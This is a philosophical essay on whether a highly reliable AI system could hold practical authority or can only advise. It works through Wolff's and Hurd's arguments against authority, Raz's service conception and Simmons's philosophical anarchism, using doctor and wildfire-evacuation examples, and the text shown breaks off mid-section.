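# The Paradox of Authority: Does Obeying a Reliable AI Abandon Autonomy?

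## Commands, advice and three questions about following an AI

In moral and legal philosophy, practical authority is the standing to give other people a duty to do something by telling them to do it. States claim it over citizens, officers over soldiers and parents over children. Philosophers contrast it with theoretical authority, which is expertise. A doctor's diagnosis gives her patient a reason to believe something, often including what he ought to do, but it does not give him a duty to obey her.

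Most people assume that both kinds of authority exist. Two philosophers have argued that no one ever has a duty to do something simply because someone else said to. Robert Paul Wolff, in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (1970), part of his book *In Defense of Anarchism*, argued that people who obey for that reason give up their moral autonomy. Heidi Hurd, in *Challenging Authority* (1991), argued that such obedience is irrational. Neither was writing about computers, but if either was right, it seems that an AI system can only advise, however reliable it becomes. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "command", "obey" and "follow" mean.

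### Power, authority and obedience

Wolff defines authority as the right to command and to be obeyed. Power is the ability to make people comply by force or threat. A robber with a gun has power over his victim, who hands over her wallet because the alternative is worse, but he has no right to the money and she has no duty to give it to him. By contrast, Wolff says he normally pays his taxes even when he thinks he could get away with not paying, because he believes the government has a right to tax him. He adds that people talk of cheating the government but not of cheating a thief.

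The word "authority" also has a descriptive use, which is easy to confuse with this one. A government has *de facto* authority when its subjects believe it has a right to rule, and *de jure*, or legitimate, authority when it does have that right. Wolff thought it possible that every belief in history that a government had a right to rule had been false.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that AI systems may acquire informal authority from users' beliefs about their competence, whatever their formal standing. There is already some evidence of this. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude and found some users who addressed it as "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for basic decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Nothing suggests that these users are typical. The researchers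 mainly studied the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and they found severe forms of that risk in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. These findings show that some people treat a chatbot as an authority, but not whether they are right to.

"Legitimate authority" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) distinguishes a mere permission to issue and enforce directives from the power to impose duties by issuing them. A directive is any utterance that tells someone what to do, whether or not it binds them. A state uses the power to impose duties when it sets a speed limit of 55 mph and drivers thereby acquire a duty to keep to it. A full right to rule combines the permission and the power, and adds a claim on subjects to do their part. Wolff and Hurd attack the power to impose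 duties, which is what "practical authority" normally means in the debate about their arguments.

Complying with someone means doing what they say for any reason, while obeying them means doing it because they said so. A driver who would never speed past a school complies with the limit there, but she is hardly obeying it, since she would drive the same way without the sign. Wolff makes a similar point about persuasion. If a man hears a "command" and comes to see that he ought to do the thing anyway, the commander has only prompted him to notice this, as a friend or his own conscience could have done. States are mostly content with compliance. But many theorists think states also claim that their say-so gives citizens a reason to act, and this is the claim in dispute.

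A person defers when she lets someone else's judgment settle a question in place of her own, whether the question is about what to believe or what to do. A patient can defer to a specialist about whether a lump is benign, even if the specialist gives no commands.

### Advice, requests and commands

Hurd sorts directives by what the speaker claims to do to the listener's reasons. Her running example is an umbrella.

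Suppose someone who is reliable about the weather advises you to take an umbrella. Her advice is good evidence that it will rain and that you will get wet without one, but any reasons to take the umbrella existed before she spoke. Advice is therefore a reason for belief, and it does not change the balance of reasons for action. Hurd concludes that advice never obligates anyone. Ignoring it may well be irrational, but any obligation to take the umbrella comes from the underlying reasons rather than from the adviser.

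Someone who makes a request is trying to give you a new reason to act. When a friend asks for help, her asking is a reason to help her, in addition to her need, which you may already have known about. David Enoch gives an example in *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011). He is writing a mediocre paper on a topic that does not much interest you, and you have no reason to read his draft until he asks you to. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent, because it comes from the fact that someone asked (or promised, or commanded) rather than from the merits of the act. Within limits, the same person could have given you a reason to do the opposite by asking for that instead. But a request is only one more thing to weigh, and other considerations can defeat it. Lewis (2018), in *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests*, defines a request as an attempt to create a reason that does not oblige.

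Suppose a mother tells her son to take his umbrella. He asks why, and she says "Because I told you to". She means this to settle the matter, not to be weighed against how much he hates the umbrella. On Hurd's account, which draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, a person who commands claims to give two reasons at once. One is a content-independent reason to do the act. The other is an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons, in this case the boy's reasons for leaving the umbrella at home. Raz calls the pair a protected reason. Hurd eventually concludes that nobody can do what a commander claims to do.

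Excluding a reason is supposed to be different from outweighing it. An outweighed reason loses to a heavier one, whereas an excluded reason plays no part in the decision, however heavy it is. Exclusion can also have a limited scope. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a manager's instruction may exclude an employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient, but leave her free to act on the fact that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. Philosophers call this replacement of a person's own weighing of reasons pre-emption. They also use the word for beliefs, when an expert's verdict replaces someone's own assessment of the evidence.

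The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003, revised 2022) reports several rivals to this account of commands. Some philosophers hold that so-called exclusionary reasons are just reasons that outweigh the others. Some doubt that there can be reasons for or against acting on other reasons, because people do not seem able to choose which reasons move them.

Hurd's best-known illustration is a red traffic light at 2 a.m., on a deserted boulevard on a clear night. If the light were advice, it would be bad advice, because it would be evidence of a danger the driver can see isn't there. If it were a request, she could decide it was ill-conceived and drive on. Yet people wait, and tend to feel guilty when they don't. Hurd's explanation is that the light appears to be a command. The driver takes it as a reason to wait and also as a reason not to act on the overwhelming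 case for going.

The lamp is a device through which a legislature issues directives, and it has no authority of its own. An AI system could be in the same position. If a county passed a law requiring drivers to follow routes given by software, the authority would be the county's.

The paradox of practical authority starts from what seems a basic rule of rationality, that people should act on the balance of reasons as they see it. Someone with practical authority could require them to act against that balance merely because she said so. So either people with such authority can demand irrational action, or nobody has it.

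Wolff finds the conflict in morality instead. He thinks people have a standing duty of moral autonomy, which means deciding for themselves what is right and taking responsibility for that decision. This leads him to philosophical anarchism, the view that no existing state (or, in stronger versions, no possible one) has a right to its citizens' obedience. A philosophical anarchist need not want to abolish the state or break its laws. The most influential defence of authority is Raz's service conception, which holds that authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Raz's account predates Hurd's article, much of which argues against it. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz describes the difficulty as justifying the subjection of one person's will to another's.

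"Autonomy" has two other meanings. Personal autonomy is shaping one's own life by one's own choices, and epistemic autonomy is forming one's beliefs by one's own assessment of the evidence. A person can exercise much of one and little of the other, as when a woman chooses her surgeon carefully and then believes everything he says. Her choice of surgeon exercises personal autonomy, but she exercises little epistemic autonomy in accepting what he tells her.

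### A doctor and an evacuation

Suppose a doctor has to choose between two treatments, exactly one of which is right for the patient. Over many such cases, she picks the right one 80 times out of 100, and an AI system picks it 95 times. These figures are invented, but Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, notes that some systems already read medical images more accurately than doctors in some cases. The capability gap is the difference between the two success rates, here 15 cases in 100.

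A gap of 15 may sound modest, but it makes overriding the AI look quite unattractive. Whenever the doctor and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. The AI is wrong in only 5 cases out of 100, so the doctor can be on the winning side of at most 5 disagreements. The AI must be on the winning side of 15 more than she is, or the totals would not come out at 80 and 95. Even in the arrangement that favours her most, then, she wins 5 disagreements and loses 20. A doctor who always backed herself would be wrong in at least four out of five of the cases where it made a difference. (This is an average, and she may know something about today's patient that changes the odds.)

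The evacuation case has a different structure. A wildfire is approaching a town, and an AI system assigns a route to each of several thousand drivers. If they all took the shortest road, it would jam, so the system sends some of them by longer routes. The plan works only if most drivers follow it, and no law requires them to.

A driver assigned one of the longer routes may be right that the other road is shorter. She might even get out sooner if she alone left the plan. But what she ought to do depends partly on what thousands of other people are doing, and they are following the assignments. Before the assignments went out, there was probably no particular road she ought to take, whereas the doctor's patient needed one treatment rather than the other even before the AI produced any output.

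### Three questions

The question "Can an AI only advise?" combines at least three questions, which may have different answers. The driver might be right to take her assigned road without checking it, and might have a reason to take it that she lacked an hour earlier, yet still owe the software nothing.

*May one follow the AI without rechecking its answer?* This question concerns deference, where reliability most obviously matters. Lange distinguishes two answers about belief. On the view he calls AI preemptionism, a reliable system's verdict should replace the user's own reasons, because of the system's track record. A doctor who combines her own judgment with that of a much better judge risks making the result worse. On the total evidence view, which Lange prefers, she should weigh the verdict together with her own reasons, since the system may have missed something that she knows. The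 two views differ less in practice than they seem to, because Lange's user still defers by default and holds back only in certain conditions, for instance when the question lies outside the system's validated domain or a comparably reliable expert disagrees. One could accept either view and still deny that any machine has the right to command anyone.

*Does the AI's say-so create a new reason to act?* In the doctor case it seems not to, for the same reason that a weather forecast does not. In the evacuation case it seems to, but "create" is ambiguous here. Brian Bix, reviewing Enoch's work in Jotwell (2012), sets out Enoch's three ways of giving someone a reason. One can point out a reason that already applies, as when a friend reminds a teacher that she is a role model for her students. One can change the facts in a way that triggers an existing reason, as when a shop raises a price and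 its customers already have a reason to limit their spending. Or one can try to make a new reason by intending to give it and getting the other person to respond to that intention, as people usually suppose requests and commands do. Enoch treats this last way as a special kind of triggering. The route assignments look most like the price rise, because they change what other drivers will do and everyone already had a reason not to block the road.

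*Does one owe the AI obedience?* That is, does the driver have a duty to do what it says simply because it says so? Wolff and Hurd deny that anyone owes anyone such obedience. A further doubt applies only to machines. Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, argues that the concept of an authoritative telling requires that it come from a personal being. If so, an AI that is not a person cannot command and can at most pass on the commands of someone who can.

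*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a discussion of AI and law-making, starts with a more practical list of capacities drawn from Raz. An authority must be able to communicate its directives to the people concerned, and they must be able to identify those directives without weighing the merits again. The second condition matters because, as the political theorist Richard Friedman argued, an authoritative utterance is no longer distinct from advice if people can recognise it only by judging whether its content deserves acceptance. Evacuation software would easily meet both conditions, since a driver can read her route off a screen without knowing why she got it. The paper also requires an authority to be able to issue directives in the first place, and Himma's doubt would apply to this capacity.

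But Himma's point, even if correct, rules the AI out because of the kind of thing it is, not because of how reliable it is, and would presumably no longer apply if an AI turned out to be a person. Wolff's and Hurd's arguments apply to every commander, human or otherwise, so if they succeed, raising the AI's success rate from 95 to 100 percent would not give it the right to command.

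## Wolff's argument that autonomy forbids obedience

In the preface to *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), Wolff recalls telling a class at Columbia University that he would state the fundamental problem of political philosophy, which was how a state could have legitimate authority over morally autonomous people, and then solve it. Midway through the semester he had to admit to the class, with embarrassment, that he had no solution. He eventually decided that he couldn't find a justification for the state's authority because there wasn't one.

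His argument has six steps:

1. People can choose how to act, so they are responsible for what they do.
2. Anyone who can also reason about her choices has a duty to take responsibility for them. This means trying to find out what she ought to do, and making the final decision herself.
3. Moral autonomy just is taking full responsibility for one's actions, so everyone who can reason has a primary duty to be autonomous.
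4. Authority is a right to other people's obedience, and to obey is to do what someone says because they said it.
5. Someone who acts for that reason has let another person make the final decision.
6. So a person who does her duty will not accept that anyone has authority over her, and it seems that no one can have it.

In *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, Gur (2024) classes Wolff's argument as *a priori* anarchism, because it is meant to show that the idea of justified authority is morally unsound. *A posteriori* anarchists, such as A. John Simmons, make the weaker claim that nobody has yet given a good argument for a general duty to obey the law.

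Steps 1 and 2 use "responsible" in different ways. A man who never thinks about what he is doing is still responsible for it. Taking responsibility requires work, which Wolff says involves gaining knowledge, reflecting on motives, predicting outcomes and criticising principles. Someone can do all of this conscientiously and still act wrongly. Vallicella, in *Notes on Anarchism II*, points out that Wolff assumes a duty to do this work, and supposes Wolff would call the assumption indispensable to moral philosophy.

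On Wolff's view, people can give up their autonomy but not their responsibility. A man who decides to obey someone without asking whether the commands are good stops deliberating about what he does, but he is still responsible for it.

### The captain's orders

Wolff's argument concerns people's reasons for acting, and it rules out very few actions. When Wolff goes on holiday to Britain, he follows British law, partly out of prudence and partly because he sees the value of order. Back home, he feels he owes American law something more because his own government made it. An anarchist would tell him this feeling is mere sentiment, and that he should follow American law for the same sorts of reasons he had in Britain.

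Wolff's best example is a sinking ship. The captain is giving orders for manning the lifeboats, and everyone else is obeying him because he is the captain. An autonomous passenger may decide that she had better do what he says too, because disobedience would cause deadly confusion. His order may even be what makes it right for her to go to a particular boat. But Wolff says she isn't obeying him. She would do the same thing for the same reason if an ordinary passenger had started shouting "orders" and people had begun to follow him in the panic, so the captain's supposed right to command plays no part in her decision.

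A driver who takes the road that evacuation software assigns her passes the same test. She would take that road no matter who had sent out the assignments, if the other drivers were following them.

### Mathematicians and explorers

Wolff lets the autonomous person take advice and learn from others, but she may learn about her moral obligations only as one mathematician learns from another, by hearing a proof and seeing for herself that it is valid, even if she could never have thought of it. She may not take claims about those obligations on trust, as people take an explorer's account of distant places they can't go and see.

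This is much stricter than a ban on obedience, since an explorer gives no orders and people who believe him aren't obeying anybody. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority*, a paper forthcoming in the journal *Ergo*, draws a parallel with a more recent objection to moral testimony, the practice of accepting a moral claim on someone else's word. The objection is that nobody has a right to be believed about moral matters, because people have a duty to form their moral beliefs for themselves.

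The restriction covers moral obligations, so it seems to leave room for relying on explorers for questions of fact. A woman leading an expedition could take an explorer's word that a river floods in May and then judge for herself whether to risk sending her party across it. It would be convenient to divide the work with AI in the same way. But Wolff says that American citizens have an obligation to master enough science to follow debates about nuclear policy and reach an independent conclusion. He adds that this is less difficult than it sounds, since policy rarely depends on technical details. Yet his own example does depend on them, because a citizen who doesn't understand radiation can have no real opinion on whether bomb shelters would work, and in his view the choice between first-strike and second-strike strategies depends on whether they would.

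Part of the difficulty is that Wolff uses two ideas of autonomy, which *The Structure of the Conflict between Authority and Autonomy* (2014) separates. Self-legislation is being the author of the norms one has to obey. Self-judgment is always judging for oneself what one ought to do and acting on that judgment. The mathematician illustrates self-judgment, since she checks the proof herself but nobody made the theorem true by willing it. Wolff turns to self-legislation when he says that people must be the authors of any commands they obey. The difference matters in his discussion of democracy.

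### His own doctor

The doctor example is more awkward for Wolff. He says that when he commits himself to whatever treatment his doctor prescribes, he forfeits his autonomy, though only about his health. But he also says that doing so is obviously reasonable in at least some situations, and wonders whether it is ever reasonable not to in a world of technical expertise.

This is hard to reconcile with a primary duty to be autonomous. Perhaps Wolff means that trusting the doctor is prudent but morally wrong. In that case, nearly everyone who has had an operation neglected a duty by having it, which seems like a reason to doubt that we have such a duty.

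A more charitable reading is that the duty has limits. Wolff says that people must achieve autonomy "wherever and whenever possible", and a man with appendicitis can't train as a doctor before he is treated. But then autonomy no longer rules out authority as such. A defender of the state can reply that citizens are in the patient's position on epidemics or monetary policy. Someone who wants people to follow a reliable AI can say the same about any question the AI judges much better than they do. If it is reasonable to trust the doctor because of his expertise, the case for trusting the AI gets stronger as its advantage over people grows.

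The doctor still has no right to his patient's obedience. A patient who stops taking his pills may be foolish, but he hasn't wronged the doctor. So Wolff's conclusion may well be true of doctors, and of AI systems too. But the duty of autonomy can't be what makes it true, because Wolff agrees that the patient may reasonably set his autonomy aside. Wolff would need another reason to deny that the expert has a right to command.

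### Laws that everyone voted for

Wolff thinks one kind of state could have authority over autonomous people. In a unanimous direct democracy, every citizen votes on every law, and a single vote against a law defeats it. Each citizen has therefore willed every law she faces, so she submits only to her own decisions. Wolff argues that this is still authority and not only self-control, because the laws come from the whole community acting together, and its police will enforce them against a citizen who voted for a law and now resists it.

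He admits that such a state could work only in unusual conditions. His examples are religious and utopian communities, some Israeli kibbutzim, and groups of self-interested people who all know that they would lose by leaving. The state stops functioning when its members seriously disagree.

More familiar democracies don't qualify. A representative who votes as he thinks best isn't carrying out his constituents' will, even if they like the results. Wolff proposed, more than half in earnest, that the government attach voting machines to people's television sets so that the country could debate bills during the week and vote on them each Friday. This would do away with representatives, but the minority would still have to submit to laws they had voted against.

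The exemption for unanimity covers even some people who obey against their own judgment. Wolff imagines a community that votes unanimously for principles of compulsory arbitration, and a member who later loses a case. He says that she must obey the arbitrators "whatever" they decide, because the principles that guide them came from her own will, and that she keeps her autonomy while doing so. But she didn't make the ruling, and she may think the arbitrators misapplied the principles. She is self-legislating, but not acting on her own judgment of the case. The same is true of a citizen who voted for a law last year and has since changed her mind.

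If these people are autonomous, autonomy doesn't require them to make every final decision. The doctors in a hospital might unanimously adopt a protocol for following a diagnostic AI, with standards they set themselves. By this reasoning, they could follow results they disagreed with and remain autonomous, though the authority would belong to the doctors as a group, not to the software.

Wolff won't say the same about a promise to accept majority rule. He calls it "voluntary slavery", because the citizens would bind themselves to laws they reject. Yet he grants that the promise would give the citizens a duty to obey and the state a right to command them. This means that legitimate authority is possible if citizens give up their autonomy, so step 6 must be weakened from the claim that no one can have authority to the claim that no one should grant it. Beauchamp and Witkowski (1973), in *A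 Critique of Pure Anarchism*, charged him with a crucial inconsistency in his arguments about legitimacy, and he does seem inconsistent on this point at least.

Simmons raised a further problem involving promises. If you promise to help a friend move house on Saturday, she gains some authority over what you do that day, even if by then you would rather do something else. If promising to obey a state violates autonomy, it isn't clear why promising to help a friend doesn't.

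Ward, in *Never Trust a Wolff?*, defends Wolff by distinguishing the two promises. You and your friend know roughly what you have agreed to. The state can change its laws after you promise, so you have agreed to obey whatever laws it later makes. Ward takes this idea from Jeffrey Reiman, an early critic of the book, who called it "wild-card morality". Ward concludes that a promise to obey the state is void from the start. The distinction is a good one, but it works better as a repair of Wolff's argument than as a reading of it, since Wolff says that such a promise obligates people just as any other would.

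### How Kantian the argument is

The idea of autonomy as submission to laws one has made for oneself comes from Kant. In *The Completion of Kant's Moral Philosophy in the Tenets of the Rechtslehre*, Wolff (2017) writes that Kant aimed to find principles that bind all rational agents merely because they are rational. A duty to be autonomous would fit well among them. Wolff did not argue for such principles in 1970, and admitted in the preface that he had "simply taken for granted an entire ethical theory".

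Three years later he published *The Autonomy of Reason*, a commentary on Kant. Ward reports that Wolff turned out to reject much of Kant's ethics. He accepted the categorical imperative as a test of consistency, which can show that an action is impermissible, but denied that it could establish any positive duties. He thought that moral obligations arise from agreements people freely make with each other.

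This leaves the duty of autonomy without an obvious source, since nobody acquires it by agreement. Wolff could answer that agreements create only the duties people owe to one another, and that each person owes autonomy to herself, but he would then need a separate argument for that duty. The only support he gives in his 1970 book is that people have free will and can reason about their choices, and having an ability doesn't normally give someone a duty to use it at every opportunity.

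Baugh's thesis on Wolff, *Strange anarchy*, argues that some forms of authority are compatible with autonomy. In a later essay Baugh went further and claimed that a Wolffian is autonomous so long as she pursues her own goals consistently, whatever they are, and so would break any promise that got in her way. Ward answers that the consistency requirement forbids breaking such promises. A teacher may spend Monday napping, but not once he has agreed to meet his students that day. This seems to deal with the worry about promises, but it doesn't explain why autonomy should come before everything else the teacher has reason to care about.

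Kant himself defended the state. Hanna, in *Exiting the State and Debunking the State of Nature*, argues that Kant's official political theory is incompatible with his ethics, and that his real view was anarchist. Hanna acknowledges that most Kant scholars disagree. If he is right, Wolff's conclusion is closer to Kant's real view than Kant's own political writings are, but the argument for the duty would still be missing.

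*Liberal Theories of Political Authority* (Coyne, 2021) presents a version of the conflict that does not rely on Kant. It starts from the liberal commitment to respecting autonomy. Coyne takes this to mean that citizens have an obligation to act on their moral reasons as they understand them, whereas a state with authority has a right to have them set some of those reasons aside.

### From taking responsibility to making every decision

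Step 2 conflates trying to find out what one ought to do with making the final decision oneself. Wolff connects them by definition, since he says that taking responsibility means making the final decisions. But a person can do the first without the second. Someone who tries hard to find out which treatment is right may discover that the best method is to ask a person who is right more often than she is. Wolff's description of what people mean by a responsible individual requires only that she not neglect the attempt to find out what is right, and she seems to meet that standard.

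He could reply that she has found out whom to trust but not why the treatment is right, and that she might go along with something terrible if that person recommended it. This worry deserves some weight. Gur quotes the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who studied how far people would go in hurting a stranger on an experimenter's orders. Milgram thought the most far-reaching consequence of submitting to authority was that people lose their sense of responsibility.

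But Wolff himself insists that people who lose their sense of responsibility are still responsible. Someone who fears terrible orders can refuse them without deciding everything else for herself. Wolff holds that a man who submits to all commands except commands to kill has also forfeited his autonomy. According to Egoumenides (2014), in *Philosophical Anarchism and Political Obligation*, Raz holds that people can surrender their judgment and keep their moral responsibility. To rule this out, Wolff would have to show that deliberating matters in itself, even when it makes a person more likely to do the wrong thing, and he doesn't try to.

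### A duty to be as autonomous as possible

Wolff's final conclusion is that if everyone has a continuing obligation to achieve "the highest degree of autonomy possible", there appears to be no state that anyone has a duty to obey.

It isn't clear that this obligation makes sense, because a person's time is limited. A citizen who studies nuclear strategy until she can judge it for herself has less time to study oncology, pensions and bridge safety. To decide as many important questions as she can, she will have to leave some to other people. So even a person who cared only about her own autonomy would sometimes defer. Gur reaches a related conclusion, that if Raz's defence of authority succeeds, it does so by letting one aspect of a person's autonomy give way to another.

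Autonomy can also conflict with other people's interests. Ward lists several critics who complained that Wolff prized autonomy at the expense of other virtues. A surgeon who insists on working everything out for herself, for instance, may be admirably autonomous while her patients do worse. It is very hard to believe that she has a duty to be autonomous that nothing can outweigh, not even her duty to her patients. But if that duty can be outweighed, autonomy is one consideration among several, and a defender of authority can argue that other duties sometimes outweigh it.

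A more modest duty is easier to accept, perhaps a duty to think for oneself about the questions that matter most, or to stay independent enough to notice when leaders ask for something wicked. But a citizen could do both and still obey many laws because they are laws.

Vallicella argues in *Notes on Anarchism III* that even if perfectly rational people had no need to obey anyone, it wouldn't follow that obedience is unjustified for people as they are. Children and some adults don't know their own best interests, and he thinks that obeying someone wise and benevolent does not violate their autonomy. Children are a weak counterexample, since Wolff already holds them to the duty of autonomy only so far as their reason has developed. Adults are a better one, although Wolff would certainly deny that an adult who obeys such a person stays autonomous. Vallicella thinks a single possible case would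 be enough to refute Wolff, because he takes Wolff to hold that no authority is compatible with autonomy. Wolff does make an exception for unanimous direct democracy, but it wouldn't cover obedience to a wise and benevolent dictator.

### The doctor and the AI

The doctor in the earlier example is right 80 times in 100, and the AI system is right 95 times. She is responsible for what she gives the patient, whatever the AI recommends. She has to try to find out which treatment is right, and the AI's answer is the best evidence she has.

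If she follows the AI because of its record, then by the sinking ship test she isn't obeying it, since she would follow the same recommendation from a colleague with an equally good record. Steps 4 and 5 are about obedience, so they give her no reason to stop following it. But if the hospital orders her to follow the AI, Wolff's argument applies to that order.

The comparison with mathematicians implies a stricter standard, that she should act only on what she can see for herself. She may be unable to follow the AI's reasoning, or she may follow it and remain unconvinced. Under this standard, she will then back her own view whenever she and the AI disagree. Unless the AI's explanations change her mind, fifteen more patients in every hundred will get the wrong treatment than if she had followed its advice. Given what Wolff says about his own doctor, he probably wouldn't ask this of her.

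He also has less reason to ask it if the question is purely factual, because his comparison was about learning one's moral obligations. The example makes the question look factual by stipulating that exactly one treatment is right. Real choices often involve trade-offs. One treatment might give the patient a few more months, while the other spares him months of nausea. If the AI outputs only "operate", a doctor who accepts it also accepts a view about how much nausea a few months of life are worth, and she accepts that view the way people accept an explorer's report.

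Wolff's argument is most persuasive here. The doctor could ask the AI for the survival odds and likely side effects, trust it completely about both, and then decide with the patient which matters more. The AI's 95 per cent record is a reason to trust its predictions, but it isn't evidence that the AI would make that decision better than the doctor and patient.

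## Doing what one is told without a duty to obey

Someone who denies any duty to obey the law can still comply with nearly all of it. In Wolff's example, a passenger goes to the lifeboat the captain assigns because confusion would lead to deaths. Later philosophical anarchists explain most ordinary compliance in a similar way, though few of them accept Wolff's claim that legitimate authority is impossible.

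### States that could be legitimate but aren't

Simmons argues in *El anarquismo filosófico* (a Spanish translation of his 1996 English essay) that all existing states are illegitimate but that a legitimate one is possible. He thinks anarchists who value free choice have no good objection to a state that all its members freely agreed to join, unless they also deny that promises are binding. *State-Tolerant Anarchism*, a more recent defence of an anarchist position, sides with him against Wolff.

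Existing states aren't like that, since most people never chose the one they live in. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, distinguishes between justifying a kind of state and showing that a particular state is legitimate. A kind of state is justified if it is morally acceptable and better than any feasible way of living without a state. Whether a particular state is legitimate depends on its actual dealings with the people it governs and, in the Lockean tradition Simmons follows, on whether they consented. So a state could be of an excellent kind and still have no right to rule. If it were imposed by force, the people it governed would not owe it obedience, even if it protected them very well.

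Simmons also rejects the main attempts to justify a duty to obey without relying on consent. One argues from fairness that people who benefit from their fellow citizens' sacrifices owe a share of the effort in return. He replies that it is not unfair to benefit incidentally from a scheme one never chose to join.

He compares the state to a company. A company may be efficient and generous, but neither quality entitles it to bill someone who has never dealt with it.

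An AI's reliability looks like a quality of this sort. If its success rate rises from 95 to 100 per cent, a doctor has more reason to follow it, but nothing has happened between them that would give her a duty to obey it. This explains her lack of a duty better than Wolff's view does, because it doesn't require her to make every decision herself. But it shows less than Wolff's view would. Simmons thinks people can bind themselves by agreement, so his view shows only that reliability isn't enough for authority. It leaves open whether someone could acquire a duty to follow an AI by agreeing to.

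Egoumenides defends what she calls critical philosophical anarchism. She starts from a distinction drawn by John Horton, a defender of political obligation. "Positive" anarchists argue that no state could have authority, while "negative" anarchists conclude that no state has it, because every attempt to justify it has failed. Her own version is closer to the negative kind, but she wants it to do more than report failures. She accepts that good reasons can help to justify a state, but still insists on the value of choice in political relations. She criticises defenders of the state for supposing that it makes people autonomous by serving their good reasons, when at best it allows them to be autonomous.

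People could easily make the same mistake about AI. A system that always recommends the treatment a patient has most reason to want serves him well, but its reliability doesn't mean that he has chosen the treatment or given the system any right to choose for him. Egoumenides also sees justification as an endless process, and a person who took this attitude to an AI would keep asking whether its record still supported following it.

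### Why anarchists mostly keep the law

Simmons calls his position "weak" anarchism. "Strong" anarchists think people have a duty to oppose an illegitimate state and, as far as they can, get rid of it. Weak anarchists think only that people have no general duty to obey. A benevolent dictatorship, for example, may lack the right to rule but still be too decent to be worth overthrowing.

In Simmons's view, obeying the law needs a justification just as much as disobeying it does. But there is often a good one that has nothing to do with authority:

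- *Independent duties.* Murder and assault would be wrong if no law forbade them.
- *Harm from disorder.* Breaking some laws causes widespread suffering, even when the conduct would have been harmless if the law had been different.
- *Other people's expectations.* People make plans on the assumption that others will follow certain rules, and it can be wrong to upset those plans.
- *Prudence.* Lawbreakers risk fines, prison and their neighbours' disapproval.

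Some of these reasons fall short of duties. Simmons points out that nobody has a duty to tell a polite stranger the time, though there is obviously some reason to do it.

Chaim Gans, another critic of philosophical anarchism, called it toothless. He found the gap between its radical claims and its mild advice embarrassing, and thought anarchists relied on trivial cases for support, such as crossing an empty street at three in the morning. Worse, he thought they rejected the usual arguments for a duty to obey and then used the same arguments to explain why people should mostly comply.

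Simmons answers that a collection of reasons isn't a general duty. The reasons vary in weight from one law to another, and sometimes none of them applies. And a driver who keeps to the speed limit to protect children crossing the road owes this to them, not to the government. The distinction makes a practical difference beyond empty streets, since Simmons thinks people may do no wrong in refusing military service or certain taxes, or in breaking laws against victimless crimes.

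This seems to answer the charge of inconsistency. A person can coherently think that she ought to do most of what the law requires, but not because the law requires it. It is harder to say whether she is also right about taxes, because one person's unpaid taxes rarely do noticeable harm, although there would be harm if nobody paid.

### Are most legal philosophers anarchists?

In *You Might be an Anarchist if …* (2024), Ehrenberg argues that many people hold anarchist views without knowing it. By anarchism he means the conceptual claim, which he finds in Wolff, that law cannot create obligations, setting aside laws that people have agreed to. He thinks three well-known theories imply that law can't create new reasons for action. An obligation is, among other things, a reason for action, so if he is right, anyone who holds one of these theories must also accept that law can't create obligations.

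One is reductionism about practical authority, the view that all legitimate practical authority is really theoretical authority. He names Hurd as a reductionist. On this view, a statute is like a doctor's instruction to eat an apple a day. People learn from it what they already had reason to do, or what officials will do to them if they don't comply. Most reductionists recognize that they are anarchists and accept this.

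Another is Enoch's account of reason-giving, in which an order triggers a conditional reason that the person already had. Enoch reads the condition as part of what the reason is for, so the citizen had a reason to do-this-if-ordered all along, and the order adds no force of its own. Ehrenberg infers from this account that people are born with all the reasons they will ever have, in conditional form, and says that Enoch accepted this in correspondence.

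The third theory, natural law, is the most surprising inclusion because natural lawyers usually argue that law binds people. They hold that government-made laws get their force from reason or from God, often because the laws serve the common good. Suppose a law requires citizens to pay tax by a certain date in April. The date is new, but the citizens already had a duty to support worthwhile institutions, and Ehrenberg argues that all the law's force comes from that older duty.

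He thinks Raz can probably avoid anarchism. In Raz's view, reasons that existed before a directive can justify it without supplying all of its force. The tax law also gives citizens an exclusionary reason, which they did not have before the legislature acted.

The whole argument depends on what counts as a new reason, as Ehrenberg acknowledges. Barbara Levenbook, reviewing his article in Jotwell (2025), thinks this is the best place to challenge him, though she doubts that many people are equipped to do so. In *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, Flanigan (2019) argues that people have moral reasons to obey the law because it is the law, which philosophical anarchists deny. Flanigan explains these reasons through grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another. If Flanigan is right, anarchism is false, though the three theories could still imply anarchism. A natural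 lawyer might also appeal to grounding to show that laws create new reasons. Ehrenberg replies that, in natural law theory, the force of those reasons must still come from the deeper principle.

Ehrenberg's test also has a simpler problem. A man might believe that God gave everyone a standing duty to do whatever the king commands. He thinks this duty existed before any of the king's commands, and that each command only triggers it. On Ehrenberg's test, the king creates no new obligations and the man comes close to being an anarchist. (Ehrenberg would not classify him this way if this were God's only instruction.) Yet the man thinks he must do what the king says because the king said it, which is what Wolff and Simmons deny.

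So Ehrenberg conflates the question of where a duty to obey ultimately gets its force with the question of whether there is such a duty. His argument works for reductionists, who think a directive is only information. It works less well for Enoch, because a person whose duty to obey is conditional could still have to do what she was told. Ehrenberg also argues that natural lawyers must always check a law's content against other moral requirements, so its force can't be independent of its content. That doesn't seem to follow, because a soldier who has to refuse orders to commit atrocities may still have a duty to follow his other orders without assessing their merits.

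If Ehrenberg were right after all, the claim that an AI can only advise would be less interesting than it sounds, because many philosophers would have to say that a parliament can only advise too.

### The complier and the obedient person

Suppose two doctors use the same AI system and have followed all its recommendations for a year. As in the earlier example, the AI's success rate is 95% and each doctor's is 80%. One doctor believes she has a duty to follow the recommendations because they come from the AI. The other, the complier, follows them only because her patients do better when she does, and believes she has no duty to follow them.

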